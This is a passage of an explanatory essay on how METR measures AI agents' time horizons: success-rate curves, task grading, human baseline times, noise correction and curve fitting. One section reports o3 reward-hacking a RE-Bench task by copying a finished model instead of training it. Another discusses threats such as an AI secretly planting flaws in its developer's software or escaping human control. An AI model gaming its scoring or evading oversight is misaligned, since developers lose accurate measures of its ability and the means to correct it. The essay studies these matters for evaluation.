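METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests a simple mechanism. Suppose a task consists of many small steps, all of which have to go right, and the AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon becomes a half-life:

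p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. A system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is why a system with a one-day time horizon can't complete a two-day task as reliably by doing a day's work twice.

The model has no separate slope, so it predicts the same ratio between any two horizons for every system. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's 15.

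Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six systems and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison and called the results suggestive. People's success rate in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes.

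The model fits Opus 4.6 much less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times METR's figure. One possible reason, given in Ord's paper, is that some tasks carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others. Each task could then follow the half-life rule while the average over all tasks did not. The system would fail some short but risky tasks and pass some long but safe ones, which would make the combined curve flatter. The mechanism could therefore still be right, but the poor fit shows that dividing a 50% horizon by three is not a reliable way to get the 80% horizon.

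### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

The two curves give very different horizons when extended to a 99% success rate. METR's formula becomes h × (1/99)^(1/β), which gives about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, while Ord's model gives about 10 minutes. METR's formula also gives about 36 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a longer horizon than for Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 came out a year later and is far more capable. These figures come from the assumed shapes of the curves, not from evidence about 99% reliability.

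Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. So many are needed because a system that fails 1% of tasks would pass 30 unrelated tasks in a row 74% of the time, and METR could not then tell it from a system that never fails. With 300 tasks, the chance of passing them all falls to about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The tasks must also be diverse, or the suite could lack the kind of task that the system would fail in practice.

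Measuring a 99% horizon also requires that almost none of the tasks be faulty. If 2% had broken instructions or wrong answers, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and every system would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The same faults would hardly affect a 50% horizon. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long people take.

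### What 50% means across tasks

GPT-5's 50% success rate on tasks of about two hours is an average over tasks it always passes, tasks it always fails and tasks with mixed results. This mix matters to anyone who can try a task more than once. If GPT-5 had six attempts at a two-hour task, each with an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. If it instead always passed a third of the tasks, always failed another third and had an even chance on each attempt at the rest, its success rate for a single attempt would still be 50%, but the chance of at least one success in six would be only about 66%. The chance that all six succeed would rise from under 2% to 34%.

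Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data on 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all passed or all failed 83% of the time. That figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right probability for each task. Some agreement is expected because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given system, but the extra agreement means that the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it easy or hard for a particular system.

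A system that passes or fails a task six times in a row will not necessarily do so every time. With a 90% chance of success on each attempt, it would pass all six 53% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would fail all six just as often, but would probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Six attempts are enough to show that tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but not that a task is out of reach for someone willing to try many times.

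### Moss's claim that 80% horizons are ten times too high

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that because of these differences in difficulty, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on chance. An 80% horizon can then have two meanings. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of attempts at tasks of that length picked at random.

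The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it. If a system has an 80% chance of success on a typical task, an easier task can add at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can subtract up to 80. Suppose a third of the tasks are typical, a third are easier, with 20 times the odds of success, and a third are harder, with one-twentieth the odds. The success rates are then 80%, 99% and 17%, which average 65%. At 50%, the gains and losses balance, so both definitions give the same horizon.

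Moss argued that METR was publishing typical horizons, whereas someone about to give an AI system a task needs the marginal one. The gap between them was large. Thomas Kwa compared the figures for the latest system in a comment on the post, and thought that this system was Claude Opus 4.5:

| 80% horizon | METR | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
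| Latest system (probably Claude Opus 4.5) | 42 minutes | 110 minutes | 5 minutes |

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the pooled results of all tasks, so at one hour, for example, the curve estimates the average success rate over easy and hard one-hour tasks. The spread in difficulty makes the curve flatter, which already shortens the 80% horizon. METR couldn't have calculated a typical horizon, because its method estimates a task's difficulty only from its length. Nguyen and Fithian also define a time horizon by the average success rate over tasks of a given length, and treat METR's curve as one way of estimating it.

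Moss conceded in the comments that calling METR's figure typical was wrong, but didn't accept that the figure was marginal either, because METR never explicitly averages over the range of difficulties. This objection is weak, because a curve fitted directly to pooled results doesn't need that step. Moss has updated the post with newer data and with plots of both kinds of curve, but the claim of a tenfold error is still in the title.

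Moss's marginal horizons may be so short because the model treats all human times as exact. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that many of these times are experts' estimates, and had heard that only about 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. An error in the human time makes a task look unusually easy or hard for its length. Moss's model treats this as real variation in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician's own model also calculates marginal horizons, but uses only tasks with measured times. Its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's.

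Moss is right that users need the average over all tasks of a given length. But METR's curve already estimates this average, so the tenfold correction is unjustified. The statistician's result suggests that METR's 80% horizons could even be too short.

### How a score becomes a pass or a fail

All of these calculations start from attempts that METR has marked as passes or failures. For HCAST tasks with a graded score, such as the speed of a program, an attempt passes if it reaches the target score that METR set for its human baseliners when measuring how long they took to reach it.

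For RE-Bench, the collection of machine learning research problems, METR did the reverse by giving people eight hours and asking them to get the best score they could. The pass mark is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues note that these people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark.

Kwa and colleagues also tried using the scores directly, so that a score of 0.5 out of 1 counted as half a success. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overstates its ability because, on most tasks, averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance in half of all attempts. Under this rule, a system that scored 0.5 on every attempt would have a 50% success rate even if it never finished a task.

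METR must also decide how to treat reward hacks, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. In one RE-Bench task, a system must make a training program run faster while still producing almost the same model. It can cheat by copying the finished model instead of training it. METR reported that o3 exploited the scoring of this task in nearly every attempt.

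METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the score, which can greatly affect the measured horizon. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a preliminary horizon of about 5.7 hours in April 2026 if reward hacks counted as failures, and 13 hours if they counted as passes. The article wrongly describes a time horizon as the time a system can work on its own, so its figures may be unreliable too.

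Counting a cheated attempt as a pass overstates what the system has shown it can do. The lower figure, which counts such attempts as failures, may underestimate a system that often cheats on tasks it could have done honestly.

### When people grade the work

Even honest work that passes an automatic test may not be good enough to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment with 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's curve predicts about 43% for tasks of this length, so the tasks were not unusually hard.

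METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, and none was ready to use. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The system's work therefore had some value even though it failed the stricter standard. The estimate is rough because METR's own staff made it from only four solutions.

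METR (2026) followed this up with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions from five models and 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told who or what had written them. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written solutions, so METR divided the AI systems' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness. An approval rate of 34% would therefore become 50%.

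After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the success rate on the automatic tests. They would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed. Some of the rejected solutions broke other parts of the software or did not fix the bug, while others were only badly written. The gap hardly changed when METR counted a solution as a pass if a maintainer considered it more than 80% finished, so missing finishing touches do not fully explain it.

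METR doesn't conclude that AI systems can't meet the maintainers' standard. The systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and later models may do better.

A stricter pass mark can shorten a horizon as much as a higher required success rate can. Suppose a system has a slope of 1 and reviewers reject a quarter of its passes at every task length. To reach 50% after review, it must pass the automatic tests two-thirds of the time, which it does on tasks half as long as its original 50% horizon, so the review halves that horizon. If reviewers reject half of its passes, it can't reach 50% on tasks of any length and has no 50% horizon.

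Human judgement also limits how high a success rate METR could use. If the pass mark were one maintainer's approval, without any adjustment, even the accepted human-written solutions would pass only 68% of the time, so an 80% horizon would make no sense. Some reviewers are also more consistent than others. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade work on one of METR's own projects, different maintainers' scores had correlations of 88 to 91%, but outside contractors' scores had correlations of only 50 to 60%.

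Newer systems still do worse when people have to judge the result. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update included a task in which AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Which success rate fits which danger

Some dangers require only occasional success. An attacker who uses an AI system to break into computer networks can retry after a failure and easily tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. A 50% horizon therefore understates what such an attacker can do, and a 10% or 20% horizon would be more informative. Repeated attempts at one target are less useful than this calculation suggests, because an AI system that fails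 once on a target is likely to fail on it again. But the attacker can often try a different target, perhaps one the AI system can break into every time.

Horizons at low success rates are hard to measure too. On METR's curve, the 20% horizon is h × 4^(1/β), which is nearly four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it failed every attempt at the few tasks of two to four hours in the first suite. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives about 120 hours, four times the length of the longest task in TH1.1.

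Other dangers leave little room for error. An AI system that tried to hide a flaw in its developer's software might get only one chance, because a developer that noticed the attempt would investigate. If such a plan had ten stages and a mistake at any stage ended it, an 80% chance of success at each stage would give the whole plan an 11% chance of working. A 99% chance at each stage would raise that to 90%. Kwa writes in the post for METR that some ordinary tasks, too, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

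For dangers of this kind, even METR's 80% horizon probably overstates what a system can do, because few of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used carry a penalty for a single mistake. A system that passes 80% of their tasks would pass fewer if its first mistake ended the attempt.

Evaluators often use the same success rate to assess several dangers. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it considered whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself and operate outside human control. For both dangers, it cited a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, as part of its case that the risk was low. A success rate of 50% or lower seems reasonable for assessing AI research, because much of that work consists of experiments that a system can repeat and check. A system trying to escape human control might be shut down after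 one visible mistake, so assessing that danger calls for a higher rate. But Kwa and colleagues write that a system able to do month-long tasks even half the time might be capable of catastrophic harm.

The right standard for success also depends on the danger. A program that breaks into a network doesn't need good documentation or a tidy style, so the automatic test is closer to what an attacker needs than a maintainer's approval is. For research, the maintainers' stricter standard is the better guide, because later work builds on earlier work and a hidden flaw can spoil months of it.

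## How human completion times are measured

The tasks and the pass mark determine which attempts an AI system passes, and METR uses human completion times to convert those passes into hours. The published figures therefore depend on whom it times, what it pays them for and which of their attempts it counts.

### Who the baseliners are and what METR pays them for

For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench were outside contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could spot cheating, and threw out HCAST attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool.

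METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. The speed bonus discouraged people from stretching out the work, but the scheme also made it profitable to guess quickly or to abandon a hard task for one likely to pay more. This matters a great deal for the baseliners' success rates.

METR timed its own staff on the SWAA tasks, which take only seconds. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, far too much for a task that takes less than two seconds. Staff therefore used a web page with a timer that stopped as soon as they chose an answer.

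The human times for longer tasks do include this kind of overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to route network traffic between machines. A task with a human time of ten minutes may therefore involve only a few minutes of programming.

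### Averages and failed attempts

Kwa writes in the January 2026 post for METR that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. If it raised all human times by that much, every horizon would also grow by 25%. The geometric mean is closer to a typical baseliner's time, but an employer who pays by the hour would need the arithmetic mean to predict the total bill for many tasks.

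How METR treats failed attempts makes a bigger difference. People succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, and METR ignores the failures when it calculates human times. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in three, and the last gives up after five. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successes, which is 2 hours 27 minutes. But the last person would have needed more than five hours, and counting even five would raise the mean to 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 27% longer.

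The eight-hour pay limit adds to the problem. Someone who would have needed 12 hours will probably stop at eight and count as a failure, while a faster person finishes and sets the human time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that METR's human times are probably too short for reasons like this, especially on longer tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. Times that are too short make AI systems look less capable than they are.

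ErnestScribbler estimated in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026 that counting failed attempts as evidence that tasks take longer raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

METR left the failures out partly because including them would have meant estimating how people's chance of success on each task grows with the time they spend, which would have taken many more attempts. Many failures also seemed to have little to do with how hard the task would be for an AI system. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom.

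Kwa mentions survival analysis as a way to include the failures. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so only a minimum survival time is known for them. Similarly, if a baseliner gives up after three hours, we know the task takes that person more than three hours. People who quit after ten minutes would hardly affect the result, because almost every task takes longer than that, but people with the wrong expertise would affect it much more. If a web developer spends seven hours failing to speed up a program for graphics chips, that counts as evidence of a very long task, even if a specialist could finish it in one hour. An adjustment of 28 to 47% may therefore be too large, but ignoring every failure almost certainly makes the human times too short.

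### Newcomers and maintainers

Faster baseliners would shorten the horizons. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish METR's tasks sooner than its baseliners did. If they needed half the time, a 12-hour horizon would become six hours. The average software engineer would probably be slower than METR's baseliners, whom Kwa and colleagues consider much more skilled than average.

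Knowing the code can matter even more than general skill. Kwa and colleagues took several real issues, which are requests for a repair or an improvement, from one of METR's own software projects. They compared the time that the project's maintainers needed with the time that contractors needed when they saw the code for the first time:

| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
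| Repair a plotting step that stopped because of a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 |
| Change how an error-bar calculation weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 |
| Complete one half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

The contractor's solution to the second issue still needed changes before the project could accept it, and the contractor on the third issue worked on a slightly different version.

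AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, and AI systems of that period usually passed tasks of that length. Yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never succeeded at it in 30 attempts. The contractors were slower often because they didn't know the project's tools, while the AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase.

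A company that measured tasks by its own maintainers' time would therefore get much shorter horizons. For work like these four issues, a 12-hour horizon in contractors' time would be between 40 minutes and about two hours in maintainers' time. But four small jobs from one project can't give a general conversion rate. The ratio is probably smaller for the tasks in METR's suite, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge.

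### Tasks without a timed attempt

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. Nguyen and Fithian report that the share of tasks without usable human times had grown to 29% in TH1.1, or about 66 of 228 tasks. METR had either failed to get enough successful attempts at these tasks or judged the attempts invalid.

In TH1.1, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have only an estimated human completion time. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 such tasks in TH1 and on 5 in TH1.1, so the increase in long tasks came entirely from tasks with estimated times.

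The five long tasks with human times may be the five RE-Bench tasks, whose human time of eight hours is the time limit METR gave baseliners rather than a measured completion time. If so, METR has not measured how long people take to finish any of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more. The pay limit makes this plausible, since few people would keep working unpaid.

To estimate a human time, a METR researcher can look at similar tasks with measured times, look at trial runs that didn't follow the rules for baseliners, or ask an expert. The results are sometimes odd. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that, for a task its writer contributed, METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version. METR does correct its figures. For TH1.1, it altered 53 tasks and changed the human times of about half of them.

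Cotra says these "guesstimated" times are one reason horizons for the newest systems are much noisier than those from 2025. Kwa reports a related warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up during 2025 if its time estimates for long tasks are generally too high or too low. Older systems could do few of those tasks, so errors in the estimates would mainly affect the newer systems' horizons.

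### How far off the human times are

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR measured how much human times vary by comparing the times of several people who had completed the same task. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which METR approximated with the geometric mean. A task that truly takes three hours would usually get a time between one and nine hours. METR also checked estimates that researchers had made before anyone completed a timed attempt at the task, and about 80% were within a factor of four.

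Averaging several attempts reduces the error. By METR's figures, if a task has two successful attempts, their geometric mean has an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of the true length. Most of the longest tasks have only an estimated length, so this doesn't help with them. Based on the spread METR measured, about 70% of estimates would be within a factor of three, somewhat better than the 60% that Barry, the statistician who works with METR, had heard.

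The tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number of overestimates, so these errors don't simply cancel out. A task can have the longest human time in the suite because it really takes the longest or because its estimate is much too high. Similarly, the pupils with the highest marks in one exam include some who had a lucky day and will do worse in the next.

A hypothetical example shows how this lengthens a horizon. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that truly take people four hours and 10 that take 16. An AI system passes 60% of its attempts at the four-hour tasks and 20% at the 16-hour tasks. With correct human times, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 5.5 hours.

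Now suppose one in ten of the four-hour tasks has a human time four times too long, and one in ten of the 16-hour tasks has a human time four times too short. The error rate is the same in both groups, but there are far more four-hour tasks, so 10 of them move up while only one 16-hour task moves down:

| Recorded human time | Tasks in the group | AI success rate with correct times | AI success rate with errors |
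|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 90 four-hour tasks and 1 sixteen-hour task | 60% | 60% |
| 16 hours | 9 sixteen-hour tasks and 10 four-hour tasks | 20% | 41% |

The system now appears to pass 41% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, because more than half of the tasks in that group are really four-hour tasks. The fitted 50% horizon rises from about 5.5 to 8.2 hours. The curve also becomes flatter, so the 80% horizon falls from nearly two hours to under 40 minutes.

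The real suite has tasks of many more lengths and a smoother spread of errors, but METR expects the errors to shift horizons in the same directions. The 50% horizons of the best systems are probably too long, since few tasks beyond those horizons have reliable human times that could correct the curve. The 80% horizons of most systems are probably too short.

### Removing noise by adding more

METR can't remove the errors directly because it doesn't know which human times are wrong. It used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". SIMEX makes the data worse by known amounts, measures how the result changes, and then follows the trend backwards to guess what perfect data would have given. METR applied it to time horizons as follows:

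1. Decide how much noise the human times already contain. METR used the spreads it had measured, with less noise for tasks that had several successful attempts and more for tasks with only an estimate. It assumed that the SWAA times had no noise.
2. Multiply each of the other human times by a random factor to add more noise. METR did this for several amounts of extra noise and made 200 data sets for each amount.
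3. Fit the usual curve to every data set and record the new horizon.
4. Fit a trend through the results. METR assumed the form H(λ) = H(0) × e^(bλ), where λ is the amount of added noise, H(λ) is the horizon with that noise, and b describes how quickly the horizon changes. At λ = 0 the data are unchanged, and at λ = 1 they have as much extra noise as METR thinks they already contained.
5. Set λ to −1, which should correspond to taking away the original noise.

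Removing the estimated noise reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. On the fitted trend, adding the estimated noise a second time multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.57, so removing the original noise divides it by the same factor.

METR repeated the calculation with three other curves, and the corrected 50% horizons ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. Without the public tasks, the range was 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. The agreement between curves is encouraging, but they all relied on the same assumptions about the noise, and an error in those assumptions would make all the results wrong.

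Chance also makes the correction very uncertain. When METR added the same amount of noise again, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0 and 150% in the middle 95% of the data sets. Reversing a 150% increase means dividing by 2.5, a 60% reduction, so METR says it can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. That would put the horizon anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours. METR has also observed only what happens when noise increases, and the trend may not continue in the same way when noise decreases.

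METR also ran a simpler check in which it counted every task with a human time above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which limits the effect of overestimates. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours because those systems passed more than half of their attempts even at the longest tasks. METR concludes that extreme overestimates for a few very long tasks don't explain the long horizons. However, the cap can't correct errors in recorded times below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours. It would also shorten horizons somewhat even if every human time were correct, so the 10 to 15% fall doesn't measure the error.

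According to the SIMEX results, noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5. Their horizons were well within the suite's range of task lengths, with plenty of longer tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

ErnestScribbler approached the same problem by carrying the uncertainty in each human time through to the horizons and the doubling time. The aim was to allow for tasks with few successful attempts, failed attempts, and tasks with only an estimate. The reanalysis gave these results:

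| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Let human times vary within their uncertainty | Intervals around horizons become 14% wider |
| Count failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Make all human times too long or too short by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

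The 14% is compatible with METR's finding that noise could have inflated Opus 4.6's horizon by more than half, because an estimate can be much too high even if its interval is only slightly too narrow. The interval's width describes how much the result varies, while SIMEX tries to measure how far the estimate itself has shifted.

The factor of 2.3 comes from an error shared by all tasks, which would arise if METR had recruited people who were consistently slower than the professionals it wanted to represent. ErnestScribbler set the size of the error equal to the typical difference between two people on the same task, which gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours for a 12-hour horizon. This range shows how sensitive the horizon is to the choice of people, but an error this large is less likely for a whole group than for one person, because a group's average varies less than an individual's time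 unless METR's recruitment favours unusually fast or slow people.

Errors in human times change the doubling time if they are proportionally larger for longer tasks, but not if they scale every time by the same factor. Assigning stronger baseliners to harder tasks could cause the first kind of error. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this, and asked METR for the necessary data.

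Suppose a typical baseliner would need one hour for an easy task and 16 hours for a hard one, but METR gave the hard task to someone who finished it in eight. If AI time horizons grew from the easy task's length to the hard task's length over a year, the measured horizon would rise from one hour to eight, which is three doublings, or one every four months. With a typical baseliner's times, it would rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, or one every three months. Giving harder tasks to faster baseliners would therefore make progress look slower than it was.

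### Judging AI systems against people's success rates

METR's baseliners also fail, so one can calculate a time horizon for them. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the human attempts, the baseliners' 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken at face value, the result implied that the best AI systems would overtake people in less than seven months.

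Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and some people attempted tasks outside their expertise. For example, suppose people succeed in 40% of their attempts at tasks of a certain length, and half of the failures come from the payment scheme or a poor match of expertise. Excluding those failures would raise the success rate to 40 out of 70, or 57%, and bring that length inside the 50% horizon.

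*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum essay, argues for using the human results anyway, on the grounds that a fixed success rate has no clear connection to human performance. On METR's tasks, people's success rate falls to about 22% on 16-hour tasks, and extending the curve gives about 3% for month-long tasks. The author sees no reason to require an AI system to pass half of such tasks before considering it as capable as a person.

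The essay proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task length at which an AI system succeeds at least as often as METR's baseliners. GPT-5 does better than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, nearly twice its 50% horizon, and worse on longer ones. The essay estimates that human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for 50% horizons over the same period.

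The faster growth comes largely from the shape of the curves. People's success rate falls more gradually with task length than that of most AI systems. As the slope of an AI system's curve approaches the human slope, the crossing point moves rapidly towards longer tasks. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, while several AI systems all have a 50% horizon of three hours but different slopes. METR's formula then gives:

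| Slope of the AI system | 80% horizon | Human-relative horizon | Success rate of both at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45 minutes | 6 hours | 33% |
| 0.75 | 28 minutes | 12 hours | 26% |
| 0.6 | 18 minutes | 96 hours | 11% |
| 0.5 | 11 minutes | no limit | the curves never meet |

The 50% horizon is the same in every row, but the human-relative horizon grows from six hours to infinity. The 80% horizon falls by three quarters, because a system with a flatter curve fails more of the short tasks. A system could therefore improve its human-relative horizon by getting worse at short tasks.

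This happened to an extreme degree when Claude Opus 4.5's slope had roughly caught up with the baseliners'. Another forum post was titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. The essay's author replied that the result showed the need for better human data, and agreed that human-relative horizons depend heavily on the baseliners' success rates.

The author thinks the date when AI systems overtake people at every task length is more stable. He or she projected September 2026 using METR's human data, December 2026 if people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they could complete 80%. These projections assume that the time horizon grows at an accelerating rate until it becomes infinite. The author found statistical support for that pattern but warned that the result depended on which AI systems the analysis included.

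Comparing AI systems' success rates with people's at each task length is a sensible way to test whether the systems have reached human ability, which METR's 50% horizon doesn't measure. But METR's existing data are a poor basis for the comparison, because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up on the long tasks that determine where the human and AI success curves cross. A fair test would pay suitably qualified people to keep working on long tasks and count all their failures. METR would also need people to finish tasks that take well over eight hours, for which it currently has mostly estimated times.

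## How the curve is fitted

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Most earlier systems' 50% horizons changed less. The tasks, attempts and human times stayed the same, so the whole difference came from how the software fitted the curve.

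### The mistake METR corrected

METR's maximum-likelihood method looks for the horizon h and slope β with the highest log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gave to the results, after weighting the tasks. As METR explained in its March note, the faulty software looked for the highest value of something slightly different:

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

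The β² term penalises steep curves. Programmers often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep a few data points from influencing a model too much. Here it made every curve a little too flat. Lowering the slope from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.19, from 1 to 0.81. With C = 10, the software therefore selected the flatter curve unless that curve's log-likelihood was lower by more than 0.019. METR's corrected software still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

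Flattening the curve lengthens the horizons of strong systems and shortens those of weak ones. The penalty applied only to the slope, so the software could still raise or lower the whole curve to match the system's overall success rate. The curve therefore turned around a point somewhere in the middle of the data. A strong system's success rate at that point is above 50%, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak system's is already below 50% there, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

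Suppose a strong system passes 75% of 30-minute tasks and a weak one passes 25%, and both curves turn around that length:

| System | Slope (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.0 | 90 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Strong | 0.8 | 118 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Weak | 1.0 | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Weak | 0.8 | 7.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

METR found the same pattern in its real results. The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons of both.

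### Why failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

The corrected curves can still be too flat, because AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the log-likelihood falls sharply when a confident prediction is wrong. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7 if its predicted probability was 50%, by 2.3 if it was 10%, and by 6.9 if it was 0.1%. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% therefore lowers it as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted success rate of 50%.

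METR gives the example of a system that passes 90% of a group of tasks for which the curve predicted 99.9%. The log-likelihood penalizes that prediction about as much as a prediction of 50% for every task in the group, even though 99.9% is far closer to the true rate. The fit avoids this penalty with a flatter curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks. But a logistic curve has only one slope parameter, so the flatter curve also falls more slowly on hard tasks. The 80% horizon gets shorter and, for a strong system, the 50% horizon gets longer.

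To show the size of the effect, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Each pair of horizons implies a slope, about 0.6 for the real results and 0.9 for the altered ones, and from these we can calculate the rest of the two curves:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, altered results |
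|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

Opus 4.6's results on long tasks were identical in both cases, so a system that never failed an easy task would have had a 50% horizon three hours shorter than one that sometimes did. A measure of ability should rise when a system fails fewer easy tasks. Opus 4.6 was the only system whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. METR thinks this is because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the task suite, where there are few harder tasks to constrain the curve.

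### Other curves through the same results

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. Several of them keep the logistic curve but make it less sensitive to failures on easy tasks:

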